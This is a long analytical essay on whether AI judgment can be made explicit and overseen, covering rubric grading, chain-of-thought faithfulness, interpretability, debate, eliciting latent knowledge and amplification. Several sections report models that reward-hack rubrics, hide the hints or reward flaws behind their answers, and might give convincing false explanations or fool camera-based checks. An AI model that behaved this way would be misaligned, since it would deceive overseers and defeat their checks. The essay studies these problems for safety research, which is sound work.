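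To check the grader, GPT-4.1, OpenAI compared it with physicians on 34 criteria that many conversations share. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed these data, which contain 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 out of 1 on macro-F1, which averages separate scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The physicians marked 77 percent of the criteria as met, so a program that always answered "met" would score 0.87 on "met" verdicts and 0 on "not met" verdicts, for an average of about 0.44.

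Agreement between GPT-4.1 and the physicians ranged from 55 to 75 percent, as did agreement between physicians, so the model graded about as well as a doctor would have. But the comparison did not cover the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. The physicians used for comparison also often disagreed with each other, giving different verdicts in 22.5 percent of cases, even though each verdict concerned one criterion and one answer.

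Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why the physicians disagreed. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in the grades. The choice of criterion explained 15.8 percent, and the remaining 81.8 percent depended on the particular case or on chance. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked necessary context, but missing context accounted for only a small part of the disagreement. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Breaking a judgment into criteria makes each disagreement easier to locate than it was with MYCIN, whose judges disagreed about whole prescriptions. But somebody still has to judge whether an answer meets each criterion, and most of the shared criteria use evaluative language.

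A rubric also leaves out the reasons for its criteria. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because the physicians chose and weighted the criteria without recording why one mattered more than another or what medical evidence supported them. Clancey made the same complaint about the tetracycline rule. *GAPS* instead uses a program to derive criteria from clinical guidelines, so each criterion has a source.

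Later benchmarks report similar or slightly better agreement. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, the grader's agreement was 0.779 with a group made up mostly of junior doctors and 0.738 with a more senior group. In *MedRealMM* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, the grader and the physicians agreed less about whether an answer contained something good (0.768, where 1 is perfect) than about whether it contained something bad (0.920), and the physicians gave credit more generously. Researchers also reuse the older criteria on new systems. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 HealthBench criteria to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results.

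All these tests measure agreement with doctors, and rubrics are also fairly easy to check. The tests don't measure faithfulness, because people apply the rubric to a finished answer, which the model may have produced in an entirely different way.

### What happens when a model trains on a rubric

Rubrics can also serve as training rewards. A second model, the verifier, checks an answer against the rubric, and the reward is the share of points the answer earns. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the written criteria shape the model's behaviour and gaps in them matter more.

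Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on thousands of medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They ran the training once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models judge whether the answers met the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. With the weak verifier on medical questions, all three judges rejected 39 percent of the new credit at first and 65 percent later. With the strong verifier, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

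Weak and strong verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes. The most common was giving full credit to an answer that contained only one of the two things a criterion required. They also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for text on roughly the right topic.

A better verifier fixes only part of the problem, because the rubric itself can be incomplete. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the answer from the model trained with the strong verifier on 85.8 percent of the medical questions. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

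Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely explanation in the rubrics. About 90 percent of the points were for including something, and under 9 percent were for being correct or for leaving something out. A model can therefore earn points by writing longer answers with more claims, some of which are false. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. These rubrics came from an automated collection, but the HealthBench physicians' rubrics had a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76 percent of the weight on inclusion. The evidence is a correlation, since nobody retrained the model on a more balanced rubric. The judges without the rubric were also language models, not doctors, so their preference isn't conclusive.

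This is a coverage gap like those in expert systems, but PUFF would be given a case of a fourth type of lung disease only when such a patient happened to come in. Training, by contrast, rewards whatever raises the score, so the model increasingly exploits the gaps. Researchers have proposed at least two remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model never trains twice on the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training begins.

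### Does the written reasoning state what moved the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning reliably showed what led to the answer, an overseer could simply read it. By 2023 researchers had shown that an irrelevant feature of the prompt can change a model's answer while the model's explanation omits that feature. In 2025 Anthropic tested models trained specifically to reason.

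The method is to add something that influences a model's answer and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026), on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a careful version. The researchers add a hint toward a wrong answer to questions that a model answers correctly. They count only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch. A second language model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If 50 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges that influence in 10 of them, the score is 20 percent.

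Anthropic's experiments used six kinds of hint, and the rate at which models disclosed a hint they had used was often below 20 percent. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts that training that rewarded correct answers raised this rate at first, but the improvement soon plateaued. The models also failed to mention in their reasoning when they were exploiting a flaw in their reward. Anthropic's researchers concluded that reading the reasoning can catch bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

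Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supports it with a different argument each time.

More encouragingly, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained to reason were more faithful than ordinary ones, though still far from perfect. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the reasoning also tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model may have to write out the steps of a long calculation to complete it, but it can use a hint without writing anything. Ericsson and Simon had made a similar point about people who think aloud. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research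 in which models appeared faithful but left out factors an overseer would need to know about.

Hint tests are useful but limited because they measure faithfulness to one known cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that looks for causes nobody planted. The program runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations, and another model flags any surprising behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

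In one case a user's code contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that returned numbers from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2. The model Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The names "max" and "min" were one possible cause. When the program renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 answers.

Anyone with access to the model can check that explanation, because it predicts what will happen after a specific change. Most of the other reasons in this section can't be checked this way. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. The explanation covers only which part of the prompt mattered, not how the model computed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they trust the measured results of the edits more than the sentences that summarise them.

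They also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, including on hint tests and on types of prompt not used in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. The gains on hint tests may not reflect a broader improvement, since Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier training method that gained 35 percentage points on such tests but only 2 on more general questions.

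### How much the labelled features cover

Another approach is to look inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder approximates each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and researchers label each feature by the text that triggers it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic did this in 2024 for the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, the features accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. That figure measures how closely the features reproduce the model's internal state, which is nearer to faithfulness than to agreement. Other studies measure different things, such as the share of the paths through a model that run through known features, so their percentages aren't comparable. None of these percentages measures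 how much of a judgment the labels explain, because a small unexplained remainder could decide the answer and a label may be wrong. The labels are short enough to read, but they may not help an overseer much. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong language model access to sparse autoencoders and two other tools for reading activations, and asked it to predict whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' output often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them.

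### Conventions drawn from an agent's failures

The last experiment, *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026), starts from mistakes, as ripple-down rules do. It deals with agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks such as querying a database or serving a customer. An agent may fail because of a single bad decision among a dozen harmless ones. Because experts have limited time, SynAct tries to find that decision before involving one.

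It runs each training task eight times and looks for moments when the agent was in the same situation but did different things. It then calculates how much the choice of action reveals about how the run ended, using the same calculation ID3 uses to choose a question. Suppose the eight runs split evenly between two actions and evenly between two endings. If the action fully determines the ending, the score is 1 bit. If each action led to one ending three times and the other once, the score is only about 0.19 bits. If all eight runs end the same way, the score is 0 and the choice apparently made no difference. The calculation doesn't require information about which endings were right, so it also works on tasks where every run failed.

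The expert receives the highest-scoring decisions together, writes a convention of two to four lines, and describes the mistake it should prevent. In one test, a game, the agent makes objects from recipes. Under the expert's convention, the agent should check that it has all the ingredients before it makes anything, work out the total raw materials first, and make the simpler parts before the final object. The convention also includes the line "Never repeat the same craft or get command more than twice in a row". None of this mentions a particular recipe, so it applies to new ones.

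On new tasks, the agent first tries without the convention. If it fails, the agent's own model checks whether the failure matches the described mistake, and if so, the agent tries again with the convention in its instructions. Across four types of task and four small or medium-sized models, this raised the success rate by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round of advice. Liu and colleagues also report a gain of 11.7 points, but they used the same test scores to pick the best of ten rounds in each case, so the lower figure is fairer.

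The convention can't spoil a task that the agent has already completed, so it avoids the interference that made XCON's rules so hard to maintain. But it depends on a checker that can tell whether the first attempt succeeded, which many real tasks don't have. It also wastes effort, since between 48 and 84 percent of the second attempts, depending on the type of task, went to failures that the convention could not repair. In one comparison, a single round of advice based on randomly chosen decisions helped about as much as advice based on carefully chosen ones, apparently because one kind of mistake often dominated and the expert found it in whichever decisions they reviewed.

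SynAct measures whether the written advice improves the agent's results, not whether it agrees with or faithfully describes the agent's judgment. The convention states what the agent should have done where its judgment failed. It is easy to read, and its effect on new tasks is easy to test, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how well people could check the convention.

They did not test human experts either. The "expert" was Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than the agents, and they leave open whether a person would write the same conventions. When they used the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the expert instead, the average gain on the tasks where the agent tried again fell from 8.8 to 4.9 points. One of Sonnet's conventions, for a command-line task, recommended a mistake that the evidence showed should be avoided. It did no harm because the agent never used it, since the accompanying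 description of the mistake matched none of the agent's failures.

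## Does the failure of expert systems show that learned judgment cannot be made explicit?

The best lists of principles drawn from people's choices reproduced about two thirds of new choices. Better lists might capture the rest, but Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no list of readable rules could. Cheng, of Tsinghua University, uses the history of expert systems as a premise in a proof by contradiction:

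1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the supposition.

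Cheng concludes that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that readable rules can't capture, because expert systems already had whatever rules could capture and it wasn't enough.

### Two meanings of "expert system"

The fourth step is mostly right as history. No expert system could write an essay or answer whatever a user typed. But "strictly" is a little too strong, since in early 2024 DXplain did about as well as two leading chatbots at diagnosis, though only at that task.

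The argument is flawed because "expert system" changes its meaning between the third step and the fourth. In the third it means any possible set of readable rules, including sets nobody has thought of, while in the fourth it means the programs people built, mostly from interviews. The poor performance of those programs is little evidence of what other rules could do. For example, the soybean pathologists' own rules fell well short of the induced ones.

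Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, instead attributes the failure to expert systems' dependence on people for both facts and rules, and their inability to learn patterns from data. If that was the main weakness, the failure is evidence about the method of having people supply the rules, and does not settle what rules can express.

Cheng's conclusion also would not follow from the premises, even if they were all true. They would show that rules leave something out, but not that the missing part is the valuable part. A model for reading chest X-rays might follow a readable set of rules on every real patient and depart from them only on blank or corrupted images. Nobody could fully explain that model in Cheng's sense, but the unexplained part would be worthless.

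The definition in the second step is also very demanding. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a drug for one patient doesn't need rules for everything else the model does. Karvonen and colleagues' explanation of the wrong number range covered just one mistake, and Cheng accepts that such local explanations are valuable and thinks interpretability research should aim for them. The argument therefore largely doesn't apply to overseeing single decisions.

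Cheng also rejects three ways that AI might do the explaining. Cheng argues that a model can't fully explain itself because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A larger model could explain a smaller one, but then somebody would have to explain the larger one. A person and a model working together would still be two systems that can't explain themselves.

The appeal to Gödel doesn't work. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements. A system can still contain a complete description of itself. For example, programmers have written short programs that print their own code. The regress is a problem if overseers have to trust the larger model, but they don't have to when they can check what it produces, as with the software proofs that Claude wrote and a proof checker tested.

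Cheng's practical advice is to limit what a model can do, for example through permission controls, rather than trust it to have good intentions. This is sensible whether or not the proof works. But somebody still has to decide which permissions to grant, and a reason they could check would help.

### Cook Ding and the finite program

Cheng has another argument, which doesn't depend on the history of expert systems. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic some 2,300 years old, Cook Ding is a master at cutting up oxen. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke and the angle of his wrist at the time. Cheng calls this continuous coupling and argues that separate if-then rules can't capture it, however many there are. On this view, tacit knowledge is impossible to write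 down, and not merely too long. (The Dreyfuses said something similar about expert drivers.)

Cheng is not quite consistent about this. In the same discussion, Cheng concedes that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every branch of Cook Ding's decisions and that only practical limits prevent it, which again makes the problem one of length.

Rules can also contain formulas. In Newton's theory of gravity, the pull on each planet depends on where all the other bodies are. These variables are as tightly coupled as any in butchery, yet the law fits on one line. A person may understand a rule like this perfectly and still be unable to predict its results, because working out where several planets will be in a thousand years takes an enormous amount of arithmetic.

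A language model is a finite program that multiplies and adds stored numbers of limited precision and applies a few simple functions to the results. Somebody could write each operation as a rule, and the rules would reproduce the model exactly. So a complete set of explicit rules does exist, but nobody could read it. A person reading one parameter per second for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 14,000 years to read a model with 100 billion parameters, and would probably understand nothing at the end.

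Cheng's claim is about readable rules, so this doesn't refute it. But it changes the question to how short a set of rules can be while still matching the model closely enough to be useful.

### What the complexity theorems rule out

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model *f* and its explanation *g* as two functions, each of which assigns an output to every input. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem is that, for some fixed constant *c*:

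if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one input *x*

An explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong about the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the short program for the explanation would also compute the model. The model would then be no more complex than the explanation, which contradicts the assumption.

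This is the strongest support for Cheng's position because it applies to every possible explanation, not just the ones people have tried. Rao has proved it. Cheng cites it and correctly describes it as weaker than the claim that the valuable part and the unexplainable part are the same.

The theorem guarantees only that an explanation will be wrong on at least one input. An explanation that correctly predicts a model's yes-or-no answer on all but one of a trillion inputs is consistent with the theorem, and most overseers would be very happy with it. Rao distinguishes worst-case error, the error on the input where the explanation does worst, from expected error, the average over the inputs that are likely to occur. The one mistake in this example makes the worst-case error as large as it can be, but if all the inputs are equally likely, the expected error is only one in a trillion.

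This matters for Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The proof relies on a bound for worst-case error, so it does not establish the same limit for a regulator concerned with average error.

The result is also hard to apply to a particular model. If the model's parameters contain a lot of repetition, the shortest equivalent program is much smaller than the file on disk. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can measure how much less complex a given explanation is than the model. Rao also proves that, for a given length, the best explanation of a model's behaviour near one input is on average at least as accurate as the best explanation of all its behaviour. Rao therefore suggests that regulators require explanations that serve a stated purpose, cover the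 inputs that matter for it and have a stated tolerance for error.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that depends on more than one odd input. They measure how badly a model does by its surprise at the right output. If the model gave that output a probability of 1/2, the surprise is 1 bit, and if it gave it 1/4, the surprise is 2 bits. Leaving out some small terms, they show that for each request

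surprise + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the right output, given the request

Suppose the shortest program that turns a request into the right answer is 10,000 bits long, and the surprisal of that answer under the model is 2,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation needs about 8,000 bits, or 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, which is easy to read. If both figures were a thousand times larger, as they might be for a detailed picture, the explanation would need about a million characters, as many as a long novel.

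The limit almost disappears for a short verdict. A program needs only about one bit to choose between "yes" and "no", so the right-hand side is tiny however hard the question was. But Suzuki and Wang count an explanation as completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from it. "The model answers yes with probability 0.9" passes that test without giving a reason for the answer. They point out that their result also covers a model's internal states if those are counted as part of the output. The output is then very long, so the limit fully applies to a complete account of how the model reached its "yes".

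Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will never be completely faithful. They do not say how much a partly faithful explanation has to miss, which an overseer would most like to know.

### The price of one judgment

Length is only part of the difficulty, because somebody also has to write and test the reasons. Suppose a model classifies a bridge design as safe. Five reasons support that judgment, five more support each of those, and so on for six levels, until every reason is simple enough to check directly. The sixth level has 5⁶, or 15,625, reasons. Lenat estimated that writing one rule by hand takes 80 minutes. At that rate, the sixth level alone would take 20,833 hours, or about 10 person-years. A seventh level would raise that to 52 person-years.

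This estimate covers a single judgment and leaves out the 3,906 statements above the end points. It depends heavily on the assumed time per reason. At eight minutes per reason, the overall average for Cyc's assertions, six levels would take one person-year.

It depends even more on reuse. Many judgments about bridges rest on the same facts about steel, which have to be written only once. If a knowledge base already contains half of the 15,625 end points, the work falls by half. If it contains half of the reasons at every level, along with everything beneath them, the saving is far greater. Only 2.5 of every five reasons then need new work, so the number of new end points is 2.5⁶, or about 244.

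| Reasons already in the knowledge base, at every level | New end points with six levels | Work for six levels | Work for seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,625 | 10.4 person-years | 52 person-years |
| 15 percent | 5,893 | 3.9 person-years | 16.7 person-years |
| Half | 244 | 0.16 person-years | 0.41 person-years |

Reusing half the reasons cuts the time from ten years to about eight weeks, because each reused reason at the top level removes 3,125 end points. The amount that can be reused has varied between projects. SRI's chemistry team could take little from its existing library, while Cyc, by Lenat's account, already had most of what it needed for the Cleveland Clinic. Somebody also has to check that an old reason still holds in the new case. Cyc's rule about seeing hearts, for example, failed for a surgeon.

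An overseer may not need to go through the whole tree. In a debate, two AI models argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Beth Barnes, who worked on the method at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the models can represent the tree of questions internally and follow one path down it until they reach something a person can check. For the bridge, the judge would read five reasons at each of six levels, or 30 statements in all, and a seventh level would add five more.

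The saving depends on whether the path leads to the flaw, if there is one. One model has to be able and willing to pick out the weakest reason at each level. If both models miss a bad weld, or if neither gains anything by exposing it, the judge will inspect a sound path and approve an unsafe bridge.

### The model as the expert

Knowledge engineers had to work around their experts' time and memory. Researchers can question a model at any time and as often as they like. They can also restart it so that it has no memory of the last question, change one word and ask again. A pathologist would remember the earlier case and may try to be consistent with it. A model can also produce as many decided cases for rule induction as the budget allows, whereas the soybean study had 630 plants.

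Researchers can also look inside a model. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes natural language autoencoders, a method from Anthropic that translates a model's internal states into readable text. When researchers edited some of these texts, the model's outputs changed, which is evidence that the text captured something that affected the output, at least in those examples. But the decoded text can contain false claims, and it varies with the layer examined. The article also warns against rewarding a model for internal states that look harmless when decoded, because the model might learn to produce states that only look harmless.

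In other ways a model is a worse source than a person. A doctor and a knowledge engineer share a language and most of their common sense, but a model may sort cases by patterns for which people have no word or concept. Questioning the model will then never produce a reason that people can follow. Michie's chess master had this problem even with a decision tree.

A model may also have information that its overseers can't observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show if people carry out a given plan. Some plans involve tampering with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever really happens. The model may well represent the tampering internally, since it affects what the cameras show, but the people choosing a plan see only the predicted footage.

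Asking the model is the obvious solution, but people can train it only on questions whose answers they can judge. On those questions, reporting what it has learned and saying what a well-informed person would say may earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't determine which the model will do when it has information that people lack.

Some human experts also had reasons to hold things back, but a model's incentive to do so can come from training. If people reward explanations they find convincing, the model may learn to produce convincing explanations whether or not they are true. The hint experiments had already found models omitting hints that had influenced their answers. Repeating the question wouldn't expose a model that misled people consistently, because it would give the same false reason every time.

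One response is to reason about the model from its mechanism, without trusting samples of its behaviour or even of the behaviour of its parts. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an attempt to do this. The aim is to break the model into pieces that can't jointly mislead the people examining it. So far this is a research direction, not a method an overseer could use.

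### Small steps and the translator

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who posed the camera problem, had earlier proposed breaking hard judgments into steps that people can check. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call the method iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person who can't judge a hard question splits it into easier ones, gives each to a copy of an AI assistant and combines the answers. The assistant then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it more capable, so the person can use it to take on a harder question in the next round.

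In an article for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei use the example of defending a computer network. Somebody who couldn't plan the whole defence might still divide the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The method assumes that people can find such parts even when they can't do the whole task. The early experiments didn't test this assumption because they did not yet use feedback from people.

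Christiano gave a further reason for wanting small questions in *Universality and security amplification*. A long and clever message might persuade even a careful person to stop acting honestly, and a short question leaves much less room for that. The person answering a short question also learns little about the larger task, since "When did this happen?" could come up in working out the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano thought testers could try 100 million random questions to see whether any had a harmful effect, and that a careful overseer would probably pass.

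The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the case of a translator. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples may have no access to that skill except by using it on whole sentences. The French sentence *Il m'a posé un lapin* means "He stood me up", but literally it means that he put down a rabbit. If one person translates the verb and another the noun, they will miss the idiom. A third person could check for an idiom in a dictionary. But a good translator also hears that the speaker is more amused than hurt and chooses English to match, and may not be able to explain how.

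Christiano granted the point. He wrote, "I propose to go on breaking tasks down anyway", and accepted that the system would lose some abilities. After enough rounds, it might contain nobody who knew French, only people who could recommend a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer, working together, could make up for what they lacked by learning from outside sources, including human experts. He said it was an open question whether they could.

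Dai thought the loss would go well beyond translation. Working out what somebody means by a request, and helping them while leaving them in control, also depend on knowledge that people can't inspect in themselves. An overseer who sees only small, literal pieces may misread an ambiguous request without noticing the ambiguity, and expert systems were brittle in the same way. Dai also doubted that outside experts would solve the problem, because questioning them in small pieces would lose the same knowledge.

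Both positions rest on thought experiments, and whether learned judgment can be made explicit surely depends on the task. PUFF's diagnoses can easily be written as a few conditions on numbers. Translation is much harder to write as rules, and tact may be harder still.

### Instructions for recognising a husky

Barnes describes a different approach, based on an idea of Christiano's, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. It partly answers Dai, because people can use the skills they already have without breaking them down or writing them out. The written part contains only what they would otherwise have had to learn from the data.

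Her example is a set of labelled photographs of dogs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. The task is to label new photographs, including some of huskies on grass. A network trained on the first set may learn that a white lower half means "husky". The people doing the labelling wouldn't make that mistake, but they don't know the breeds.

The method is to search for written instructions, *z*, that do well on two counts. People have to find the instructions plausible in themselves, and people who follow them have to label the known photographs correctly. The search picks the *z* with the highest value of

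log prior(*z*) + the sum, over all labelled photographs, of log P(label | photograph, *z*)

As a made-up example, suppose people give a probability of 1 in 100 to "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and 1 in 100,000 to "a husky is a picture with a white lower half". Suppose people following either instruction would also give the right label a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 photographs. Using natural logarithms, the first term is −4.6 for the fluffy dog and −11.5 for the white picture, and the second term is −10.5 for both. The totals are −15.1 and −22.0, so the search keeps the fluffy dog. People then use that instruction to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them.

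Nobody could rate every candidate, so people would compare pairs of instructions, and a model would learn to predict their ratings. The same test could have improved the induced soybean rule for purple seed stain, which didn't require the seeds to be purple. A pathologist would have found a rule that mentioned the colour far more plausible.

Barnes calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" and describes some difficulties. Instructions covering everything in a large set of data might be too long for anyone to read without help from something like amplification or debate. Searching through long texts is hard, since a computer can't improve a paragraph by small numerical steps as it improves a network. The biggest problem is that words may be a poor way to convey some knowledge, such as the translator's skill, which the instructions would have to teach. Barnes admits that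 showing someone a few dogs probably works much better than describing them, and that people looking for features they can name may do worse than "non-verbal, unconscious pattern-recognition".

Barnes's alternative to plain text is a network with notes attached. One note might be that a unit responds to dogs' ears, and another that the last unit indicates a husky. The search would adjust the network and the notes together, and people would reject combinations that made no sense, such as a snow detector that could set off the husky unit without input from ears or fur. Parts of the network could stay unexplained. Barnes imagines a blind person sorting the photographs. Written instructions would have to begin with calculations on individual pixels, but labelled detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats would make the job manageable.

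This tries to make explicit only what happens after perception, much as PUFF left the measuring to instruments. The notes still have to be true, and it isn't clear what kind of notes would let a person access everything the network has learned. A model that acts on knowledge the notes leave out could still go wrong without anyone seeing why. A comment published with *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests restricting the model to acting on knowledge that people can read, as one way to make the approach safe.

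There is a little informal evidence that people can learn from a network in this way. OpenAI's Microscope is a collection of pictures showing what the units in several image-recognition networks respond to. Barnes reports that playing with it taught the team behind it a lot about telling dog breeds apart. But human vision is very good at telling dogs apart, and she thought it much less clear how anyone would learn protein folding this way.
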